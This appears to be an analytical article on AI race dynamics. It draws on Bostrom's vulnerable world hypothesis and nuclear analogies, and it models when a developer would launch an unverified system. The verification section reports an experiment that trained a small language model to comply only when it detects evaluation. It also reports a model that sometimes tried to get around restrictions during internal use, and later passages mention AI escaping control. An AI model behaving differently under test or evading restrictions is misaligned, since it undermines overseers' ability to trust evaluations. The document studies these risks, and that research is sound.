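# Racing for decisive strategic advantage as a reason to deploy unverified AI

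## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the meaning of decisive advantage

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that technology may at some point make the ruin of civilization the expected outcome, unless people by then govern the world very differently from today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Earlier authors had discussed it, but the scientist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knew of no in-depth treatment before Bostrom's.

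Most of Bostrom's examples involve bombs, pathogens and the climate, but in a footnote he suggests that a race to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task) could become a real case of one kind of vulnerability. The leading developer might have to launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone less careful. Whether firms and governments face that choice depends partly on what they could win by being first, and writers on the subject use several terms for this rather loosely.

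### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that always or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

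Bostrom's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only states have managed it. Bostrom imagines that a metal object, two sheets of glass and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have discovered the method. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the closures would have led people to guess why. Sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or from curiosity, and others would have followed.

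The hypothesis generalizes from that story. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has by then sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He means a world with three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
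- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Nielsen remarks that the definition mostly lists things that are absent. It differs from the "anarchy" of international relations theory, which is the lack of a government above states. Bostrom also includes states' lack of full control over the people within them, and he treats both as matters of degree. For a race between AI developers, the weakness of global governance matters most, because the actors are few and easy to find but hard to bring to an agreement and hold to it.

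Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is more than a billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression falls far below the economic threshold, since it probably shrank the world economy by no more than 15 per cent, and most of that loss lasted only a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies such as mass surveillance or world government, and he thinks a disaster well short of extinction could justify them.

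The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, since people could restrict a technology or supply the missing policing and governance. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that the evidence gives nobody good reason to be confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even in the default condition. He also allows for a range of positions in between. One can study the incentives in an AI race without settling this dispute.

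### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why:

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes").** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike").** Technology reaches a point where powerful actors "have the ability to produce civilization-devastating harms" and, so long as the default condition lasts, "face incentives to use that ability".
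- **Type-2b ("worse global warming").** A great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets").** A technology carries a hidden risk, and devastation follows by accident when people discover and use it. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

The model case of a Type-2a vulnerability is a nuclear attack that would destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate, so that each side fears being the one that waits. The danger comes from incentives that appeal to people with normal motives, such as the wish to pre-empt an adversary. Bostrom observes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear strike would be less alarming if only one in a million actors in their position would choose to. This sets a fairly demanding test for AI. The pressure to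 launch a dangerous system early would have to be strong enough to move an ordinary company board or cabinet, so a single reckless founder launching one would not establish a Type-2a vulnerability.

An AI disaster could also be of Type-0. Bostrom distinguishes Type-0 from Type-2a by what the actors would have done if they had been able to coordinate. The vulnerability is Type-0 if they would still have gone ahead together, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. It is Type-2a if they would have waited together but each pressed on for fear of the others.

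### What makes an advantage decisive

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) adds to this definition the requirement that the holder have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) define a state as having the advantage if it can get the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and can hold that position indefinitely.

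In all of these versions, whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to be safe from attack as well as able to attack. An AI system could therefore be powerful enough to devastate civilization but not to give its owner control of the world.

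Market leadership falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage. A company with the best model and the most customers has revenue and influence, but governments still control the armies and the courts. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be much more likely to have its assets seized than to get away with plundering everyone else. He added that a company might go from holding 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to 90 per cent if some resource such as AI research capacity suddenly became far more valuable, though he considered this not too likely.

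Military superiority comes closer to decisive advantage, and the usual test is whether the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes weapons that would give a state sweeping advantages, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a rival's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" on power. A state hit by the cyberweapon could still launch nuclear missiles in response, but under a strategic monopoly it would have no such option and its fate would depend on what the winner chose to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

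Public advocates of an American lead do not always distinguish decisive advantage from military superiority. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects those who have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't", alongside Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei is describing much less than complete dominance, because a country can have robust military superiority and still be unable to dictate to a rival that has nuclear submarines.

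Even sole possession of the atomic bomb is a doubtful example of decisive advantage. One commenter on Grace's post thought that the United States could have dominated the world soon after 1945 by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can test either claim, but the second commenter is surely right that a monopoly on a terrible weapon does not by itself guarantee decisive advantage.

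### Verification

Verifying an AI system's alignment means gathering good evidence that it will pursue the intended goals even when it has the power to do otherwise. This is hard because a system under test usually has little power, and its good behavior could have explanations other than alignment.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the difficulty mathematically. Let θ be a hypothesis about how the system behaves in every possible situation, perhaps because of its internal objectives. Let *E* be a finite set of tests, and let *P*<sub>θ</sub> be the probability distribution over all possible observations under *E* if θ is true. The tests verify θ only if no different hypothesis θ′ gives *P*<sub>θ′</sub> = *P*<sub>θ</sub>. If such a θ′ exists, no rule for interpreting the results can distinguish it from θ, even though the two may imply very different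 behaviour outside the tests.

This can happen when a system's behaviour depends on cues that correlate with being tested. Santos-Grueiro proves that, under explicit assumptions about how flexible such a system is and how much the testers can see, a pass shows only that the system is one of a class that comply under those tests. He trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model on purpose, but not how often one arises by accident. Santos-Grueiro stresses that behavioural tests remain informative, and that going further would take evidence beyond a system's inputs and outputs, such as its internal workings.

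Unique identification is a stricter standard than a developer needs to act responsibly. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used "safety cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An AI system counts as unverified when its developer could not honestly make such an argument about its goals.

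Gathering the evidence takes time. For the full assessment described in Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview (2026), staff inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand, generated tens or hundreds of thousands more, examined the model's internal activity, and spent many hundreds of hours of expert time. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour check, during which it kept the model out of internal tools that would let it act on its own while a team ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic learned of the most concerning behaviours only later, during monitored use inside the company.

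Anthropic's explanation is partly that many of the worst behaviours were rare, so finding them required a large number of transcripts. For example, monitoring of internal use flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one completion in 10,000, so a tester would have to examine more than 10,000 completions to expect a single example. The automated tests also had trouble imitating very long tasks, and the one-day limit focused attention on the most blatant failures. This is a company's own account of one model, which it judged to be exceptionally well aligned in average behaviour. It is still good evidence that rushed testing can miss problems, though, awkwardly, part of that evidence came from putting the model to work.

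### Deployment inside the developer

A developer deploys a system, in the sense used here, when it puts the system to work with real effects, whether for customers, for an army or in its own laboratory. The everyday sense, in which a company deploys a model when customers can use it, is too narrow for a race because a developer can gain from a system that no outsider ever sees. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively for the organization that developed it. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, above all for AI research. If a system speeds up the research that produces its successor, the leading developer gains the most from using it and pulls further ahead, a pattern they describe as "winner takes all". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal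 Deployments?* (2026) drops the word "exclusively" because a publicly sold model may also do safety-critical work for its developer.

Internal use can also be riskier than public use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change experimental code and launch training runs on the company's servers, which a public chatbot cannot do.

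The law can partly be read to cover internal deployment. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release in most of them. Company rules also vary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies its risk assessment to externally deployed models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight. The public might therefore learn late, or never, about the step that matters most in a race.

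### The argument in four links

With these terms in place, the argument that the prospect of being first leads actors to deploy unverified AI runs as follows:

1. Leading firms or governments expect a very large prize for being first.
2. Verifying a system takes time.
3. A rival may deploy its own system in that time and take the prize.
4. The leader therefore deploys without verification.

Actors respond to what they believe about decisive strategic advantage, whether or not they are right. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a lead large enough for such an advantage is less likely than proponents of racing think, but a government that disagrees will still race. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but they think a rival who believed in it might take extreme preventive action out of fear.

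Verification threatens a developer's lead only if it takes longer than the lead itself. A developer two years ahead can spend six months on tests and still be first, while a developer one month ahead cannot. Even in a close race, the leader has reason to deploy an unverified system only if it prefers the risk of doing so to the risk of coming second. That preference depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how much worse it would find a rival's victory than its own.

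## How launching an unverified AI compares with a nuclear first strike

A government that launches a surprise nuclear attack intends to destroy its enemy, while a company that deploys an unverified AI system intends to earn money or speed up its research and hopes that nothing goes wrong. Bostrom places both under Type-2a, but he uses a different thought experiment for each. His story of a bomb test that might set the atmosphere on fire fits the AI case much better than his story of a first strike.

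### Safe first strike

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. The United States and the Soviet Union then built up their arsenals, and by 1986 the world had some 70,000 warheads. Scholars disagree about how lucky the world was to avoid a nuclear war between the superpowers. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a record of near misses, that puts the chance of avoiding one below 50 per cent. He also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think that such a war was always very unlikely.

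Nuclear strategists widely believe that secure second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could still destroy the attacker, made the Cold War more stable. Missile submarines helped most, because few people thought an attacker could find and sink them all at once. Both superpowers had second-strike forces by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans favored striking the Soviet arsenal first in any crisis much more than they did later.

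The alternatives had drawbacks. For a time the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was very expensive and made accidents and unauthorized attacks more likely. Hardened silos protected missiles on land, but a side with enough of these missiles could threaten a first strike. The Soviet Union's road-mobile launchers were harder to hit, but it didn't have them until 1985.

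Bostrom then imagines that three technical facts had been different:

- Submarines are easy to track.
- Warheads are more fragile, so that one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area.
- Missile launches are very hard to detect, so that a country cannot fire back before the attacker's missiles land.

Neither side could then have counted on being able to retaliate. Whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and come through relatively unscathed.

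As a rough model, suppose a country loses *L* if its rival attacks first and *c* if it attacks first itself, and let *q* be the probability that the rival will attack if the country waits. Waiting has an expected loss of *qL*, so attacking looks better whenever *q* > *c*/*L*. When both sides have secure submarines, retaliation makes *c* nearly as large as *L*, and attacking first could be justified only if the rival were almost certain to attack. If *c* is a tenth of *L*, attacking looks better once the country puts the probability of an attack just above 10 per cent. Each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both more reason for suspicion. Bostrom thinks such mutual fear could easily set off an all-out war.

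Parts of the story are close to real history. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that, for a period, the United States knew where Soviet submarines were and could identify them by hull number. Even an "unscathed" attacker would have suffered from fallout and a worldwide depression, and perhaps from a nuclear winter, which war planners of the time largely ignored. But the planners only had to believe that they would survive to have an incentive to strike first.

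The main incentive for a nuclear first strike is to escape the fear of suffering one. Bostrom notes that the incentive would be stronger if the attacker also stood to gain, for example because new technology had made conquered land or resources more valuable. A race for superintelligence would offer both motives, since the winner prevents a rival's victory and also gains a great deal.

### Castle Bravissimo

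In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. The yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Physicists had earlier considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and had correctly concluded that it would not. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) writes that he is glad the mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen.

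"Castle Bravissimo" is Bostrom's name for a world in which physicists wrongly concluded that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. In the simplest version, they miss this danger as easily as they later missed the lithium reaction in the Castle Bravo test, and the first bomb test accidentally ends human history in 1945.

Bostrom then imagines that careful calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was well on the way to a bomb, and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world. Bostrom says it is unclear whether they would have waited or gone ahead to avoid the risk of a Nazi nuclear monopoly.

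The actors in this version don't want to destroy anything, but they have a strategic reason to proceed despite the risk. Bostrom therefore counts it as Type-2a, though here the harm is only probable and is a risk externality, a chance of harm that an actor's choice imposes on others who did not choose it. In footnote 29 to this passage, he cites a model of the race to superintelligence that he published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman.

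The two situations match closely. The bomb test corresponds to deploying the AI, the burning atmosphere to losing control of it, the ten years of study to verifying it, and the Nazi monopoly to a rival's decisive strategic advantage. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom lists AI, along with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones, among the technologies that could create something like a safe first strike, but there he is worried about states that use a technology destructively on purpose.

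*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also uses the label "Type 2a", but in a different typology, where it means an unsafe development race. Two teams compete to build powerful AI in the hope of wealth or power, and the competition leads each to take risks that society would consider irresponsible. This resembles Bostrom's footnote, but his category also covers bombs.

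### The three cases compared

| | Safe first strike | Castle Bravissimo (1 per cent version) | Launching unverified AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the actor intend the harm? | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Does the actor survive the harm? | Yes, or expects to | No | Probably not, if it loses control of a superintelligence |
| Do the actors agree about the danger? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What does one side's restraint achieve? | It exposes that side, but may calm the rival | Little, if the rival tests anyway | It depends on how careful the rival is |
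| Can retaliation remove the incentive? | Yes, if enough weapons survive | No | Only by making the prize smaller |
| How many actors can do it? | Two superpowers | A few states at most | Several firms and governments |

Intention matters mainly because it affects how hard the decision is. A leader who orders a first strike is choosing to kill millions of people, and most leaders would need an overwhelming reason to do that. Approving the launch of an unverified AI with a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe feels more like taking an ordinary business or military risk, because the launch will probably go well. Much weaker incentives would therefore persuade people with normal motives to approve it.

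Some AI launches would be deliberate attacks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that a military or terrorist organization might deploy its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors by force. A state's use of a well-verified superintelligence to disarm its enemy would also be close to a classic first strike, and verification would not protect the victims.

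The nuclear attacker in Bostrom's story expects to survive, while a developer that loses control of a superintelligence is likely to suffer with everyone else. This gives the developer a reason for restraint that the attacker lacks. A sane board would not accept a 90 per cent chance of its own death to beat a competitor. At a few per cent, the restraint is much weaker, because the board members bear only a tiny share of a global disaster but would receive a large share of the winnings. Nielsen similarly argues that markets supply safety well when customers notice the harm at once, as in aviation or when Microsoft's chatbot Tay began using racial slurs in 2016, but badly when the harm comes late or falls on third parties.

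Both sides in the Cold War knew what a warhead would do to a city. In Castle Bravissimo, everyone accepts the 1 per cent figure and knows that ten years of study would settle the question. AI developers haven't agreed on the probability of disaster or on how long they would need to study it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Rendall and his co-authors expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

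Disagreement of this kind makes a launch more likely. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which even a very unwise action becomes likely as the number of actors grows, if they share a goal but judge the evidence differently and any of them can act alone. If nine developers think a launch is too dangerous and a tenth thinks it is safe, the tenth decides for everyone. The tenth may not be responding to the race at all, since a developer that sees no danger has no reason to wait even without rivals.

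The effect of restraint depends on where the danger comes from. Whether the atmosphere can burn is a fact of physics, and it is the same for every country. If Germany was certain to test a similar bomb, an American test beforehand would have added almost nothing to the chance that the world would end, though it might have ended sooner. AI systems differ from one another. Suppose that a careful leader's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's system a 20 per cent chance, and that the two risks are independent:

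- If the leader launches and thereby stops the rival from launching, the risk is 5 per cent.
- If the leader waits and the rival launches, the risk is 20 per cent.
- If both launch, the risk is 24 per cent.

A careful leader can therefore claim to reduce the danger by going first, but only if its launch keeps the rival from launching. If the leader's pause would persuade the rival to slow down too, waiting could be safer than any launch. Bostrom doubts this, writing that one actor's added caution may not help much against a Type-2a vulnerability, and that appeals for voluntary restraint may have little effect when the risk-taker gains privately from a danger that everyone shares. A developer that pauses leaves the strategic advantage for someone else to take, whereas a country that credibly gave up the ability to strike first with nuclear weapons would remove its enemy's main reason to attack.

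An actor can also misjudge its rival's recklessness. Bostrom mentions an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, suggesting that Werner Heisenberg and Hitler discussed the possibility of a runaway chain reaction. The conversation may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb.

Second-strike forces deter a nuclear attack by threatening retaliation. They cannot work that way after an AI catastrophe, which may leave nobody to punish or to retaliate. The developer already faces ruin if its system goes wrong, so a threat to ruin it adds little. The ability to retaliate can still reduce the value of winning the race, because a state that can strike back has less to fear from coming second. A government might also threaten to attack a rival's project before the launch, but that is a different kind of deterrence.

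AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. Bostrom notes that advances in sensing, data processing and AI already threaten smaller nuclear arsenals. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make Bostrom's hypothetical of trackable submarines real. They think such fears, even if unfounded, could make states quick to strike in a crisis. A race for superintelligence could therefore risk a nuclear first strike as well as an AI accident.

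The last point of comparison is the number of actors. Bostrom expects the actors in a Type-2a case to be states and perhaps a few especially powerful organizations, and their small number gives him some hope. He says the safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Counting nuclear states understates how many people can start a nuclear war. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that officers several levels down the American chain of command had authority to launch during much of the Cold War, though those officers belonged to a single hierarchy.

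An AI race involves companies as well as governments. Nielsen thinks everyone who can help build superintelligence has an individual incentive to do so, even if it creates an enormous collective risk. Trust between the two leaders would not be enough if a third developer could launch. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so it would also be hard to know how many developers are close.

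### Would coordinated actors wait?

By Bostrom's coordination test, a race is Type-2a if the actors would have waited had they coordinated, and Type-0 if they would still have gone ahead by mistake. In Castle Bravissimo, coordinated governments would surely wait. Ten years is a short time to wait to find out whether a test will end life on Earth, and Bostrom remarks in a note that the governments might as well have put off the bomb permanently. Superintelligence could bring much greater benefits than a bomb, so delaying it would be a real loss. Bostrom allows that someone who cares a lot about people now alive may count their deaths from ageing as losses that better technology could prevent. On that view, a coordinated world would probably still accept six months of testing but might not accept fifty years.

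The answer also depends on what the actors believe. If all the leading developers thought that their systems were seriously risky and that more testing would reduce the risk, they would prefer to delay together, and a race between them would be Type-2a. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, describes a "Trust" world of this kind, in which two states both prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will exploit it. If the developers all wrongly believed their systems were safe, an agreement would change nothing and the vulnerability would be Type-0. Real developers probably hold a mix of these beliefs, so the test has no single answer. Bostrom accepts similar ambiguity in the original version of Castle Bravissimo, where the disaster could come partly from miscalculation and partly from a failure to coordinate.

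Bostrom observes that even a physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet might involve a coordination problem, because the officials who fund particle accelerators may care more about curiosity, and less about safety, than the public that pays for them. The same goes for AI companies. Their executives might agree to launch at a 3 per cent risk, while the rest of the world, which would share the danger but less of the profit, would have told them to wait. A test that counts only the executives' preferences would miss the risk externality that makes their decision a problem, so it makes more sense to include everyone who bears the risk, or at least their governments.

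*The Manhattan Trap* raises a different difficulty. It argues that the race is self-defeating, because the assumptions that might motivate a state to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would threaten that state's own security. If so, informed states would rather cooperate, and the race seems to pass Bostrom's test for a Type-2a vulnerability. But Type-2a also requires that each actor have an incentive to use its dangerous capability while the others remain free to use theirs. If racing is a bad choice for a state even when its rival races, a state that races is making a mistake. Explaining the mistake might be enough to stop the state from racing, whereas a true Type-2a case would need an agreement that the parties could enforce.

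A coordinated world might estimate a small risk correctly, accept it for the benefits, and be unlucky. This case fits neither category well, because the actors have not failed to coordinate and Type-0 requires a hidden risk that makes devastation the default outcome.

### How likely is "extremely likely"?

A single launch with a 3 per cent risk falls far short of the "extremely likely" devastation in the vulnerable world hypothesis. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a risk of 15 per cent, based on expert surveys about the transition to superintelligence, and that also falls far short. Bostrom includes "extremely likely" in his definition of a Type-1 vulnerability but not in his definition of Type-2a, so a race to launch unverified AI can meet the Type-2a definition without making the hypothesis true.

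Repeated launches could close the gap. If each launch carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* launches is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 3 per cent per launch, the chance is 26 per cent after ten launches, passes 50 per cent after 23 and reaches 95 per cent after 99. In Bostrom's similar "easy nukes" case, no single bomber could devastate civilization, but hundreds could if each destroyed a city. Rendall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence, which they regard as statistically almost certain to fail in the long run.

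The risks of successive launches may not be independent, though. In Castle Bravissimo, the whole risk comes from not knowing whether this kind of test would ignite the atmosphere. If the first test did not, a second test of the same kind would not either, so the total risk would stay near 1 per cent however often anyone repeated it. A safe AI launch is less reassuring, because developers keep building new and more capable systems. They may learn from early launches how to make later ones safer, but Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make companies and governments complacent.

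The prize also affects the number of launches. If the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, one launch may end the race before risk can accumulate over many launches. If no launch is decisive, developers can keep launching for years, but each has less to gain from being a month ahead. For a race to make devastation extremely likely, either the decisive launch must be very dangerous or smaller prizes must repeatedly tempt developers to cut corners. Ordinary profits could perhaps tempt them enough, but that would be a different argument from one about world domination.

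Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, which is a matter of degree and changes over time, rather than whether the hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not endanger the species, and by 1960 they plausibly could. This approach seems more useful for thinking about an AI race. A 3 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is 240 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to want to prevent the launch even if devastation is unlikely.

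The economist Robin Hanson distrusts this sort of reasoning. In a blog post about Bostrom's paper, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he recalls the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, and worries that focusing on extreme but very unlikely scenarios will make policy worse. Some of those scenarios suggest more governance and others less, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. This is a fair warning about AI, where nobody can measure the probabilities, but it applies less as the probability rises, since few people would ignore a 3 per cent chance of dying.

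Hanson also says he has not yet seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. This is an objection to worries about Type-1, but it has little bearing on Type-2a, where the actors are states and large organizations whose destructive power has clearly grown.

### When winning would end the race

Bostrom's default condition is dangerous partly because global governance is weak. Bostrom allows that a single superpower could make up for this if it became dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. He adds in a note that an actor with such an overwhelming advantage presumably already provides a weak or latent kind of global governance. A decisive strategic advantage would be dominance of this sort. The advantage that tempts a developer to launch early could therefore also end the condition that makes the race dangerous, and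 a supporter of racing could defend launching early as a single gamble that avoids many later ones.

However, the leader gambles on an unverified AI before it has dominance. Its rivals are still in the race and nobody can hold them to an agreement, so the incentive that defines Type-2a is fully present. Bostrom says vulnerabilities can open and close, and a winner might close this one, but only after the launch had put the world at risk.

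Dominance also requires that the winner control its AI. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy, but that an AI which escaped control might put itself at the top. A developer that skips verification to secure a win makes this outcome more likely. A smaller lead that left rivals able to resist would not produce stability either.

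Even if a state won the race, it might rule badly. *The Manhattan Trap* describes three barriers to winning: war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and the concentration of power. The last remains even if the state gets past the other two. Bostrom approves of a dominant superpower only as a means of preventing devastation, and he warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit an alternative. Hanson criticizes him for saying almost nothing more about such downsides, and argues that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for new harms. This criticism is especially apt here, because whoever was most willing to gamble could win the race and govern the world.

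Finally, the danger might continue after the race even if the winning AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Nielsen (2025) argued in a talk that the fundamental threat is the power superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than loss of control. In *Which Future?* he compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches safe, whereas societies control fire through building materials, surveillance and institutions. The dominant state would still have to stop small groups from misusing whatever its superintelligence discovered. In Bostrom's terms, it would need effective preventive policing as well as global governance.

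## When launching before verification is rational for a single actor

Launching an unverified AI and waiting to verify it are both risky. Simple arithmetic shows when a developer that considers only its own interests would prefer to launch.

### One developer's choice

This is an illustration with made-up numbers. Score the developer's own safe success as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Let *L* be the value that the developer puts on a rival's safe success, so that 1 − *L* is its enmity. (In the nuclear example, *L* stood for a loss.) Four probabilities also matter:

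- *p*, the risk that the developer's system causes a catastrophe if it launches now
- *p*′, the risk that remains after verification
- *q*, the chance that the rival launches first if the developer waits
- *r*, the risk that the rival's system causes a catastrophe

Suppose that the first launch settles the race. Launching now is then worth 1 − *p*, and waiting is worth

(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*′) + *q*(1 − *r*)*L*.

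The part before the plus sign covers the chance that the developer finishes verification in time and succeeds. The rest covers the chance that the rival launches first and succeeds. The developer prefers to launch if 1 − *p* is larger than this sum, which gives

launch threshold = *p*′ + *q*[(1 − *p*′) − (1 − *r*)*L*].

With no rival, *q* is zero and the threshold equals *p*′, so the developer launches early only if verification would not make its system any safer. The table compares a close race between bitter rivals with a looser race between friendlier ones. In both, *p*′ is 5 per cent and *r* is 30 per cent unless the table gives another figure.

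| | Bitter race | Friendlier race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival launches first (*q*) | 50% | 20% |
| Value of the rival's safe success (*L*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value of waiting | 0.545 | 0.872 |
| Launch threshold | 45.5% | 12.8% |
| Launch threshold if the rival's risk is 60% | 48.5% | 17.6% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the developer waits | 17.5% | 10% |

A developer in the bitter race would accept a 45 per cent risk of catastrophe rather than wait. Real officials might not accept that much risk, but Rendall and colleagues think officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

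Part of this willingness would be reasonable even for someone who did not care who won. In the bitter race, that person would want the developer to launch if its risk was below 17.5 per cent, the total risk from waiting. The other 28 percentage points of risk the developer would accept come from its wish to win. They equal *q*(1 − *r*)(1 − *L*), the chance of a safe victory by the rival multiplied by the developer's enmity. In the friendlier race, the wish to win adds less than 3 points.

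A more reckless rival raises the threshold, because waiting is then more likely to end in a catastrophe caused by the rival. The effect is larger in the friendlier race, where the developer regards the rival's success as a decent second best. If *L* were zero, the rival's recklessness would make no difference, because the developer would consider a safe defeat as bad as a disaster.

If the rival is certain to launch an equally dangerous system, launching is worth 1 − *p* to the developer and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*L*. The factor 1 − *p* cancels out, so the developer should launch even if *p* is 99 per cent, as long as it even slightly prefers its own victory to the rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its model of the AI race on this kind of cancellation.

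The speed of verification affects *q*. A rival with a 10 per cent chance of launching in any given month has a 47 per cent chance of launching within six months, but only a 19 per cent chance within two. Quicker but equally thorough tests would therefore make developers more willing to wait.

*L* depends on both how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the developer dislikes its rival. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Compton did not want the Nazis to win, but he thought extinction was so much worse that, on a scale where extinction is 0 and an Allied victory is 1, a Nazi victory would be close to 1.

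### Two developers with the same choice

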